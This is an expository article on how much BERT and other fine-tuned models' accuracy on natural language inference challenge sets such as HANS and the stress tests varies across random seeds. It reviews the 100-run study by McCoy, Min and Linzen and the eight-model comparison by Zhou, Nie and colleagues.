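# Variance of natural language inference challenge-set accuracy across fine-tuning random seeds

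## The inference task, the challenge sets and what a random seed changes

Variance across fine-tuning seeds is how much a model's test score changes when researchers repeat the same training and vary only the random numbers. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what the truth of one sentence implies about the truth of another. In NLI, this variance is small on ordinary tests but large on some challenge sets, which are test sets full of examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The central experiments used BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018.

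### The task and its training data

An NLI example consists of a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and "neutral" if it implies neither. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives an example of each from its training data. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him." "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me." "okay well i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", since the speaker may rent a flat there.

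Those pairs come from MultiNLI (MNLI). In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres of American English, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. They hired crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each premise: one that is definitely correct given the premise, one that might be, and one that is definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres. The development and test sets have 20,000 pairs each and cover all ten genres. Half of each set is "matched" (the five training genres) and half is "mismatched" (the other five). Four more workers labelled every development and test pair, and the majority among the five votes became the official label. Standard evaluations exclude the just under 2% of pairs that had no majority,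 which leaves 9,815 in the matched development set.

Sentences that people write under instructions share patterns. For example, the word "not" is common in the contradictions, so a model can gain accuracy by answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears, without understanding the sentence. A model that has learned such a rule will do well on any test that crowdworkers wrote under the same instructions.

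### Fine-tuning, and where chance enters

BERT's training has two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained the network on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another in the original text. In fine-tuning, a researcher trains the pretrained network further on labelled examples of one task.

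For NLI the premise and hypothesis enter the network as a single sequence, with a marker between them and another marker at the very start. The smaller version of the model, BERT-base, processes this sequence through 12 layers and produces a vector of 768 numbers at each position. The vector at the opening marker, C, stands for the whole pair. A new linear classifier, a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each label, turns C into three probabilities:

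p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

The softmax function rescales the three raw scores so that they are positive and sum to one. W has 3 × 768 = 2,304 entries, compared with roughly 110 million pretrained weights, so about 0.002% of the model is new. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, both pretrained and new. Devlin and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 32 examples, which for MNLI comes to about 36,800 updates.

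W is usually filled with random numbers before the first update. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard recipe, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The software also shuffles the training examples into a random order. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator behind these draws. Reusing a seed reproduces the same initial W and the same order, while changing it changes both. Earlier work had generally used a single seed for both, but Dodge and colleagues gave each its own seed to study their effects separately.

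The runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen differed only in these two respects. Every run started from the same public copy of the pretrained BERT-base weights and used the same MNLI examples and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for three epochs. Pretraining has its own random start and data order, but the fine-tuning seed does not affect them because pretraining is already finished.

The 2,304 random starting values in W and the order of the training examples affect how all 110 million of the network's weights change. Training computes its corrections to BERT's weights through W, so the direction in which the pretrained weights move in the first updates depends on W's random values. Each update starts from where the last one ended, so the same examples in a different order take the weights along a different path. Dropout, which sets values inside the network to zero at random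 during training, adds more randomness. Devlin and colleagues left it on at a rate of 10% while fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen list only the classifier weights and the example order as varying.

Later papers apply the same definition to larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also identifies batch order and initial parameters as the two things a seed changes, and adds that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because each run is expensive. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, likewise call the effect of seeds on fine-tuning large language models "largely overlooked".

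### HANS

Variation in accuracy across seeds is best documented on the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed HANS around three shortcuts they expected a model to learn from MNLI.

Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" would entail "The lawyer visited the doctors." Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced." Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept." The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case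 of the lexical overlap heuristic.

All three heuristics give the wrong answer in these examples and the right one in many others ("The banker near the judge saw the actor" does entail "The banker saw the actor"). Training on MNLI favors these heuristics. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 pairs in its training set that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right 89% of the time where it applies. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. The 261 pairs may be weaker evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation. The contradicting pairs also make up less than 0.1% of the training set, and a model that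 gets all such pairs wrong loses almost no accuracy on an ordinary test.

HANS contains many such pairs. A program generated them from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for nouns, verbs and prepositions. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Each of the three heuristics has five subcases in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. Each subcase has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000.

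| Heuristic | Entailed subcases (the heuristic is right) | Non-entailed subcases (the heuristic is wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | Untangling a relative clause; prepositional phrase; relative clause; conjunction; passive | Subject and object swapped; prepositional phrase; relative clause; conjunction; passive |
| Subsequence | Conjunction; adjective; object left out ("The author read"); relative clause on the object; prepositional phrase on the object | Clause after a verb misread as its object; prepositional phrase on the subject; relative clause on the subject; shortened relative clause misread as the main verb; next noun misread as a verb's object |
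| Constituent | Clause under a word such as "because"; clause outside it; clause under a verb such as "remembered"; "and"; adverbs such as "certainly" | Clause under a word such as "unless"; clause outside it; clause under a verb such as "said"; "or"; adverbs such as "probably" |

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen designed HANS to limit other influences on accuracy. They chose vocabulary that makes both sentences of a pair plausible, because a model given "The student read the book" could correctly reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" just for being absurd. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the constructions that HANS requires. Pairs that test a broader heuristic never fall under a narrower one. To check that the questions were fair, they gave a sample to 95 crowdworkers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about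 equally well on the entailed pairs (75%) and the non-entailed ones (77%), so the three heuristics are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

HANS has two labels where MNLI has three. It merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" because the two are hard to tell apart in its sentences. One example is the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge." Strictly, the actor may have helped the judge too, which suggests "neutral". But a listener would normally gather that the help went one way, and MNLI's annotators, who did not apply strict logic, might have chosen "contradiction". The model still chooses among its three labels, and the evaluator counts either "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half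 of the probability on one label.

Since half of the pairs are entailed, a model that answers "entailment" every time gets 15,000 of the 30,000 right, or 50% overall, with 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other. Choosing between the two labels at random also scores 50% overall, with 50% on each half. Researchers look at the non-entailed half because they cannot distinguish complete reliance on a shortcut from guessing by the overall score. However, a model that never answers "entailment" would score 100% on that half, and one that picks at random among its three original labels would score 67%, because two of the three count as correct. A high score on the non-entailed half is therefore a good sign only if accuracy on the entailed half also remains high.

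### The stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted a sample of the errors that a strong pre-BERT model made on MNLI by type, then wrote programs to generate new examples of the more common types. The six resulting subsets all use the usual three labels, so random guessing scores 33%.

Two of the subsets test competence. For antonymy, the program replaces a word in a sentence with its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" is followed by "I hate the Cinderella story", and the label is always "contradiction". For numerical reasoning, the premises come from a collection of algebra problems, such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags." The entailed hypothesis replaces "350 pounds" with "less than 750 pounds". The program creates a contradiction by changing a number or by putting "more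 than" or "less than" in front of the original one, as in "more than 350 pounds". It creates a neutral pair by swapping the two sentences of an entailed pair, because someone who knows only that Tim has less than 750 pounds cannot tell whether he has 350. Premise and hypothesis share nearly all their words whatever the label, so word overlap does not indicate the label. Human annotators judged 98% of a sample of these pairs to be trivial.

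Three subsets test resistance to distraction. They reuse the MNLI development examples and add a statement that is always true, so the correct label doesn't change. The word overlap subset adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. The negation subset adds "and false is not true", which introduces the potentially misleading word "not". The length mismatch subset adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. Readers who know HANS may misunderstand the name of the word overlap subset. Its extra words lower the overlap between the sentences, and the typical mistake is to miss an entailment, whereas HANS has total overlap, which can lead the model to predict entailment where there is none.

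The last subset tests the effect of noise. The program misspells one word of the hypothesis, either by swapping two neighbouring letters ("teh") or by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) lists 9,815 examples for each distraction subset, 8,243 for spelling, 7,596 for numerical reasoning and 1,561 for antonymy.

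### Two kinds of test and a measure of spread

A distribution here is the source that examples come from: the texts, the writers, their instructions and the resulting frequencies. An in-distribution test, such as the MNLI matched development set, uses new examples from the same source as the training data. Researchers use this set in place of the official test set, whose labels are not public, and it works as well as long as nobody trains on it or tunes the model to it. An out-of-distribution test draws on a different source. HANS is a clear example, since a program wrote its sentences and half of them follow patterns that are nearly absent from MNLI. The distraction subsets differ less from the training data, since they are ordinary MNLI pairs with an odd phrase attached.

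To compare how much scores move on different tests, researchers need a single number for spread, and the usual one is the standard deviation. Suppose five runs of one model score 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62% on some test. Their mean is 60, and they lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points away from it. Square these distances, add them up (10), divide by one less than the number of runs (2.5) and take the square root. The standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points. Five other runs with scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% have the same mean and a standard deviation of about 15.8. In symbols, for n runs with scores a₁ to aₙ and mean ā,

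s = √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) )

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. But runs may instead split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups with few in between. The mean then describes hardly any of them, so the lowest and highest scores are also useful. Those extremes tend to move apart as the number of runs grows, so the standard deviation is a fairer basis for comparing an experiment of ten runs with one of a hundred.

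The standard deviation across runs measures how much accuracy varies between fine-tuned models tested on the same questions. It differs from the margin of error in an opinion poll, which reflects the chance that another sample of people would have answered differently.

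## One hundred fine-tuning runs of the same BERT model

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the seed, and tested each resulting model on the MNLI matched development set and HANS. Earlier analyses of fine-tuned BERT usually used one run, and at most five. McCoy and colleagues released the results as a preprint in 2019 and published them in November 2020 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language.

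### Similar scores on MNLI

The 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, a gap of about 118 answers out of 9,815. On average, two runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples. If two runs with 84% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would both be right on 70.6% of the examples (0.84²) and both be wrong on 2.6% (0.16²), so they would agree on at most about 73%.

On the ordinary test, all 100 runs answered the same 6,526 examples correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On the other 2,763 examples, 28% of the set, the outcome depended on the seed. Two runs disagreed on about 680 examples on average. This is several times the largest gap between any two runs' total scores, so most of these disagreements must have cancelled out in the totals.

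Devlin and colleagues had already reported that fine-tuning BERT was unstable on some datasets, where a run could match the best published results or do poorly depending on the seed. A run that fails this way scores low on the ordinary test, so researchers can spot and discard it. On MNLI, they can't identify bad runs from their ordinary test scores.

### Large differences on HANS

This table shows the percentage accuracy of the 100 runs on the six HANS categories, each of which pairs a heuristic with a correct label, and on MNLI for comparison.

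| Test | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI matched development set | 84 | 85 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, entailed: lexical overlap | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, entailed: subsequence | 98 | 100 | 99 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, entailed: constituent | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| HANS, non-entailed: lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS, non-entailed: subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
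| HANS, non-entailed: constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples ranges from 5% to 55%, and its standard deviation is more than 20 times that of MNLI accuracy. The lowest-scoring run answered "entailment" almost every time the hypothesis reused the premise's words. The highest-scoring run rejected more than half of the non-entailed hypotheses while still getting at least 93% of the entailed lexical overlap examples right, as every run did. A researcher who fine-tuned BERT once could have ended up with either run, and could not have told which from its MNLI accuracy.

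An overall HANS score would hide most of this variation. The non-entailed lexical overlap examples make up one sixth of the dataset, so a 50-point difference on them changes the overall score by only about 8 points.

### Failures in every run and failures that depend on the seed

The five subcases within a category do not all behave alike. The non-entailed lexical overlap category breaks down as follows (again in per cent).

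| Subcase | Example (premise → false hypothesis) | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
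| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy on four of the subcases varies by 58 points or more between runs, while accuracy on the passive subcase hardly varies because every run fails it. The category's mean of 28% doesn't show either the wide variation in those four subcases or the consistent failure on the passive one.

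The four variable subcases also tend to rise and fall together. The five maxima in the table average 57%, and the best single run scored 55% on the whole category, so that run must have been close to the maximum on nearly every subcase. Likewise, the five minima average 5%, which is what the worst run scored. The standard deviations point the same way. If the subcases varied independently, the standard deviation of the category would be

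√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 ≈ 6.4 points,

and if they moved in perfect step it would be (17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1) / 5 = 13 points. The actual figure is 12. The seed therefore seems to affect how far a run relies on word overlap in general, more than it affects the handling of particular constructions.

Word order may explain why passives are the exception. In the passive example, the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order and leaves out "were" and "by". In the other four examples, the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. A model that had learned to detect rearranged words, but not who did what to whom, would reject those four hypotheses and still accept the passive one. McCoy, Min and Linzen did not test this explanation, but it fits their results on the subsequence heuristic, where the hypothesis always keeps the premise's word order and no run scored above 14%.

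Within the subsequence category, accuracy never exceeded 5% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". It never exceeded 2% on pairs such as "The senators paid in the office danced" and "The senators paid in the office". Accuracy varied more when a phrase separated the subject from its verb, as in "The managers near the scientist shouted", which does not entail "The scientist shouted". On those pairs, it ranged from 0% to 35%, with a mean of 12%.

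Accuracy on the constituent category has a standard deviation of only 4 points in the summary table, but some of its subcases vary widely. In one, a model given "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" should not conclude that the senators ran. Accuracy on this subcase ranged from 14% to 70%, almost as widely as on the lexical overlap subcases. On clauses that follow a verb such as "said", which doesn't commit the speaker to their truth, it ranged from 2% to 42%. The category average varies less because accuracy on other subcases stayed near zero in every run. For example, no run scored above 3% on sentences joined by "or", where neither half follows from the whole.

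All 100 runs scored 4% or lower on passives, which suggests that the failure comes from the training recipe as a whole and not from particular seeds. If 3% of seeds produced a run scoring above 4%, the chance of seeing no such run in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Such seeds are probably rarer than that, so trying more seeds is unlikely to help. On swapped subjects and objects, accuracy ranges from zero to two thirds depending on the seed, so a low score in one run supports a weaker conclusion about the recipe.

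### Comparison with the first HANS results

The original HANS experiment is a useful test of how far one run can mislead, because McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen drew conclusions from a single run of the same version of BERT, fine-tuned on the same data. Their BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, 39% on conjunctions, 49% on clauses under "if" and similar words, and 0% on the clauses outside them.

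Three of these four figures are consistent with the 100 later runs, which averaged 45% on conjunctions and 41% on clauses introduced by words such as "unless", and never exceeded 3% on the clauses outside those. The fourth figure, 0% on swapped subjects and objects, is at the bottom of the later runs' range, which extends to 66%.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen took that figure as evidence that MNLI had not made clear how to apply the distinction between subjects and objects to inference. They reasoned that BERT already had the information it needed, because other work had found that it does well on grammatical tasks that require telling the two apart. The later runs weaken the claim about MNLI, because with some seeds the same examples were enough for BERT to reject most of the swapped sentences. The average of 19% still suggests that MNLI gives only weak guidance, which would leave the result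 partly to chance.

The comparison between model types is also less reliable than it seemed. In the original experiment, BERT did noticeably better on non-entailed lexical overlap examples than three older models, two of which scored near zero. That advantage would have looked negligible with a BERT run that scored 5% and huge with one that scored 55%. Nobody can tell from single runs how much of such a gap comes from the architecture.

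### Earlier results on synthetic tasks

Three groups had already seen the same pattern in smaller networks on artificial tasks. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed. The task was to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from a set specific to that symbol. Training sequences had five to ten symbols and no repeats. On new sequences of the same kind, every run scored between 99.73% and 99.88%. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, scores ranged from 0.15% to 97.60%, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points.

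Weber and colleagues also tested sequences with repeated symbols, where scores ranged from 45.70% to 99.85%. Runs that did well on repeats tended to do badly on long sequences (correlation −0.71), and one run scored 98.55% on repeats and 0.15% on long sequences. No seed in that experiment did well on every test. By contrast, a BERT run that did well on one of the variable lexical overlap subcases usually did well on the others.

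McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" This example fits both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary ("can") to the front and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", which the second rule turns into the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" The training set contained no questions that would distinguish the two rules. They trained 100 networks, each with a different random initialisation, for every combination of six network types and two simplified versions of English, or 1,200 networks in total. One type moved the first auxiliary almost every time, whatever its initial weights. In another type, most networks did the same, but one moved the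 main verb's auxiliary with near-perfect accuracy.

In the largest of these experiments, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (*Memorize or generalize?*, 2018) trained 50,000 networks to apply two lookup tables in succession to a three-digit binary string. (McCoy, Min and Linzen give the number as 5,000.) Most of the networks learned the combinations they were trained on. On held-out inputs, average accuracy was 19.6%, and about 2% of the networks exceeded 80%.

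The 100 BERT runs showed that a large, naturally written dataset, MNLI, can also fail to determine which rule a model learns. In the other three cases, researchers had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data so that more than one rule would fit, and variation of this size might have appeared only under such artificial conditions. Nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous between word overlap and grammar, and it contains some pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic.

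### Limits of the design

One hundred runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation fairly precisely. If scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation s estimated from n runs has a standard error of about s/√(2(n − 1)). With s = 12 points and n = 100, that is 0.85 points, so another hundred runs of the same recipe would probably give a similar standard deviation.

The result may not hold for other training setups. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint. McCoy, Min and Linzen conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would increase the variation, which later experiments with several pretraining seeds could test. All the runs also used the same hyperparameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lower learning rate or longer training would bring the scores closer together, or whether every run would still fail on passives.

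The design also varied the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples together, so either one might account for most of the spread. Liška and colleagues tried to separate the two in their own task. They retrained one of their most successful initialisations 1,000 times, then did the same with one of the worst. The two sets of results looked alike, which suggests that the order of the tasks and weight updates mattered and the starting weights did not. But their networks were tiny and had no pretraining. In BERT, only the new classifier on top of the pretrained network starts from random weights, so the result could be different.

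### Local minima as a possible explanation

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the variation comes from the shape of the loss surface. The loss is a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers on the training examples, which training tries to reduce. If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there, training is a walk downhill. A local minimum is the bottom of a valley, where any small step leads upward. They propose that the surface for MNLI has many valleys of about the same depth, that models in different valleys treat HANS examples differently, and that the seed determines which valley a run reaches.

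This is plausible because pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic are so rare in MNLI that two models which differ only on them have nearly the same loss. But the losses would also be nearly the same if all the runs had stopped at different points in one wide, flat valley. The experiment recorded accuracies, which aren't enough to tell whether there is one valley or many. The explanation was a conjecture when it was published. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how other researchers have since tested it by comparing the weights and internal representations of the same 100 networks.

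If the conjecture is right, two changes should make runs more consistent. One is to use training data that cover more linguistic phenomena, so that a model that ignores them has a visibly higher loss. The other is to use models with stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. However, a stronger bias helps only if it is towards the correct solution. In the question-formation experiment, the type of network that moved the first auxiliary almost every time had consistently learned the wrong rule.

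### The comparison with human learners

McCoy, Min and Linzen contrast their models with children. The 100 models were trained on the same examples but generalised differently, whereas children hear different sentences from one another and, in a view the researchers take from the linguist Noam Chomsky, learn similar grammars. The researchers suggest that making models less variable could bring them closer to human performance on unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

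The experiment did not measure variation between people, so this argument rests on linguistic theory. The human scores on HANS are averages, which don't measure how much individuals differ.

Question formation provides more direct evidence. McCoy, Frank and Linzen compared the mistakes of their best type of network with those English-speaking children made in a 1987 study by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama. Both the children and the networks often copied the main auxiliary to the front without deleting it, as in "could his newt who can giggle could swim". The networks also often put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim", which Crain and Nakayama never observed a child doing.

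## Ten runs each of eight models on fifteen test sets

McCoy, Min and Linzen studied one model, BERT, on one challenge set, HANS, in detail. At about the same time, Zhou, Nie and colleagues ran a broader experiment with fewer runs per model, fine-tuning eight models with ten seeds each and testing them on fifteen NLI test sets. They presented it at the EMNLP conference in November 2020. Their results help show whether the variation is specific to BERT or to HANS.

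### The models and the tests

Two of the eight models, ESIM and ESIM with ELMo, use designs that predate BERT. ESIM reads the two sentences word by word with a recurrent network and then compares them. ELMo adds word representations from an early pretrained language model. The other six models are BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in a base and a large size. RoBERTa has the same structure as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much data, and XLNet was pretrained on a different task.

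Zhou and colleagues trained all eight models on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older crowdsourced NLI dataset whose premises are photo captions. Their BERT-base runs therefore used different training data from the 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen, which used only MNLI. The six pretrained models shared one set of hyperparameters, and preliminary trials suggested that tuning these made little difference.

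Three of the tests are standard ones: the matched and mismatched MNLI development sets and SNLI's own. The other twelve are challenge sets. They include HANS, the six stress-test subsets, and three others:

- Break NLI swaps words in a sentence so that the answer depends on word meaning or world knowledge.
- SNLI-hard keeps only the SNLI pairs that a classifier cannot solve from telltale patterns in one of the two sentences.
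- SICK consists of reworded photo and video captions.

The remaining two sets, from *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), test reasoning about quantities. The natural set has 1,384 pairs from news stories, Reddit headlines and older inference datasets. The synthetic set has 8,318 pairs, but 7,596 of them are the numerical stress test, so results on the synthetic set and the stress test are nearly the same evidence.

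### Which tests are unstable

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over ten runs, in percentage points, for one of the smaller models and one of the larger ones. The "normalised" columns adjust the standard deviation for test-set size.

| Test set | Examples | BERT-base: mean ± s.d. | Normalised | RoBERTa-large: mean ± s.d. | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
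| MNLI matched | 9,815 | 84.7 ± 0.24 | 1.00 | 90.0 ± 0.17 | 1.00 |
| MNLI mismatched | 9,832 | 84.9 ± 0.20 | 0.83 | 90.0 ± 0.15 | 0.88 |
| SNLI | 9,842 | 91.2 ± 0.11 | 0.48 | 93.1 ± 0.12 | 0.69 |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 81.3 ± 0.40 | 0.95 | 84.4 ± 0.30 | 1.01 |
| EQUATE, natural | 1,384 | 60.3 ± 0.63 | 1.03 | 66.1 ± 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Stress: spelling | 8,243 | 76.9 ± 0.28 | 1.04 | 85.7 ± 0.22 | 1.20 |
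| Stress: length mismatch | 9,815 | 81.8 ± 0.34 | 1.39 | 87.7 ± 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Break NLI | 8,193 | 95.5 ± 0.38 | 1.43 | 97.5 ± 0.19 | 1.03 |
| Stress: antonymy | 1,561 | 65.0 ± 0.89 | 1.46 | 79.0 ± 1.91 | 4.51 |
| SICK | 9,841 | 57.2 ± 0.34 | 1.48 | 57.8 ± 0.29 | 1.71 |
| Stress: negation | 9,815 | 55.4 ± 0.65 | 2.70 | 60.0 ± 2.04 | 12.13 |
| Stress: word overlap | 9,815 | 59.6 ± 0.90 | 3.70 | 63.1 ± 1.71 | 10.13 |
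| HANS | 30,000 | 62.3 ± 1.51 | 10.95 | 75.9 ± 0.99 | 10.27 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 8,318 | 39.4 ± 3.29 | 13.17 | 58.3 ± 4.13 | 22.36 |
| Stress: numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 39.0 ± 3.76 | 13.65 | 61.3 ± 5.25 | 27.38 |

On the standard tests, no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above 0.32 points. Accuracy was almost as stable on several challenge sets, including SNLI-hard and the natural part of EQUATE. Both models had low accuracy on the natural EQUATE pairs, but their scores varied little between runs, so difficulty alone does not make a test unstable.

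Accuracy varied most on the numerical stress test for five of the six pretrained models, and it also varied widely on HANS for all six. A single BERT-base run on the numerical test could easily score close to the 33% expected from guessing, or as high as 45%, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. XLNet-base averaged 1.3 points more than BERT-base on this test. If the scores are roughly normal, a single BERT-base run would still beat a single XLNet-base run about 41% of the time, whereas on MNLI it would almost always lose.

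Zhou and colleagues describe the instability as independent of the model because every model was unstable on some challenge sets, though not always the same ones. ESIM's standard deviation on HANS, for example, was only 0.15 points, with a mean of 49.9%. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had found that ESIM labels nearly every HANS example as entailment, so its spread is probably small because every run fails, as with BERT on passives.

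They also ran a smaller check on reading comprehension, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They trained BERT-base and XLNet-base on the SQuAD dataset and tested them on versions of it that add a distracting sentence to each passage. BERT-base's standard deviation rose from 0.13 points on the ordinary test to 0.57 on the less stable of the two altered versions. The normalised figure was 2.61, much lower than for HANS.

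### What "27 times" means

Small tests naturally give more variable scores than large ones. If a model's answers varied independently of one another, the standard deviation of its accuracy would shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this when they compared each test with the matched MNLI development set:

normalised deviation = (s_test / s_MNLI) × √(N_test / N_MNLI)

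Here s is the standard deviation across the ten runs and N is the number of examples. On the natural EQUATE set, BERT-base's standard deviation is 0.63 points, 2.6 times its figure on MNLI, but the set has only about a seventh as many examples. The normalised value is 1.03, so the set's small size accounts for practically all of the extra spread.

On HANS, BERT-base's standard deviation is about 6.3 times the MNLI figure. HANS has three times as many examples, so normalising for test-set size instead raises the ratio to 10.95.

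The paper's introduction gives the largest variance as "more than 27 times" that of the standard development set. That figure is a normalised standard deviation (27.38) for RoBERTa-large on the numerical stress test. Without normalisation, the standard deviation on the stress test is about 31 times that on the development set (5.25 to 0.17), so the variance is over 900 times as large.

The correction used to normalise the figures assumes that answers vary independently, as Zhou and colleagues point out. On the unstable sets, however, large groups of answers change together, so adding more examples of the same kind does little to steady the score. The correction therefore probably exaggerates how unstable HANS is for its size.

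The other weakness is that normalisation divides each model's figures by its own MNLI standard deviation, which is small and hard to estimate from ten runs. Adding ELMo to ESIM raised the normalised deviation on the word overlap subset from 4.63 to 15.5, mostly because the MNLI standard deviation fell from 0.32 to 0.11 points. The raw standard deviation on the subset barely changed, from 1.47 to 1.63 points. The raw standard deviations are safer for comparing models.

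### Larger models were not steadier

The large versions of the pretrained models had higher mean scores than the base versions on almost every test. On HANS, for example, BERT's mean rose from 62% to 72%. But the large versions' scores were no more consistent, as the raw standard deviations show (base version → large version, in points).

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
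| MNLI matched | 0.24 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.28 → 0.20 |
| HANS | 1.51 → 1.78 | 1.02 → 0.99 | 1.08 → 1.22 |
| Stress: numerical reasoning | 3.76 → 4.20 | 3.39 → 5.25 | 4.31 → 3.63 |
| Stress: word overlap | 0.90 → 1.71 | 0.98 → 1.71 | 2.04 → 2.37 |
| Stress: negation | 0.65 → 1.55 | 0.63 → 2.04 | 0.56 → 3.25 |

With ten runs of each model, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference. The changes in standard deviation on HANS and the numerical test could be noise, but the increase on the negation subset is large enough in all three families to be real. The larger models were 3 to 7 points more accurate on that subset on average, but their accuracy with the added "not" depended more on the seed.

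Later results on other tasks also give no reason to expect size alone to make a model more stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation on the ordinary test set was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This variation was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. Three runs is a small sample, and formatting may explain part of the low score, since that run omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

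### Reconciling the two HANS results

Zhou and colleagues report only the overall HANS score, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. McCoy, Min and Linzen found a standard deviation of 12 points for the same model, but only on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples. These make up a sixth of HANS, so they contribute about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score.

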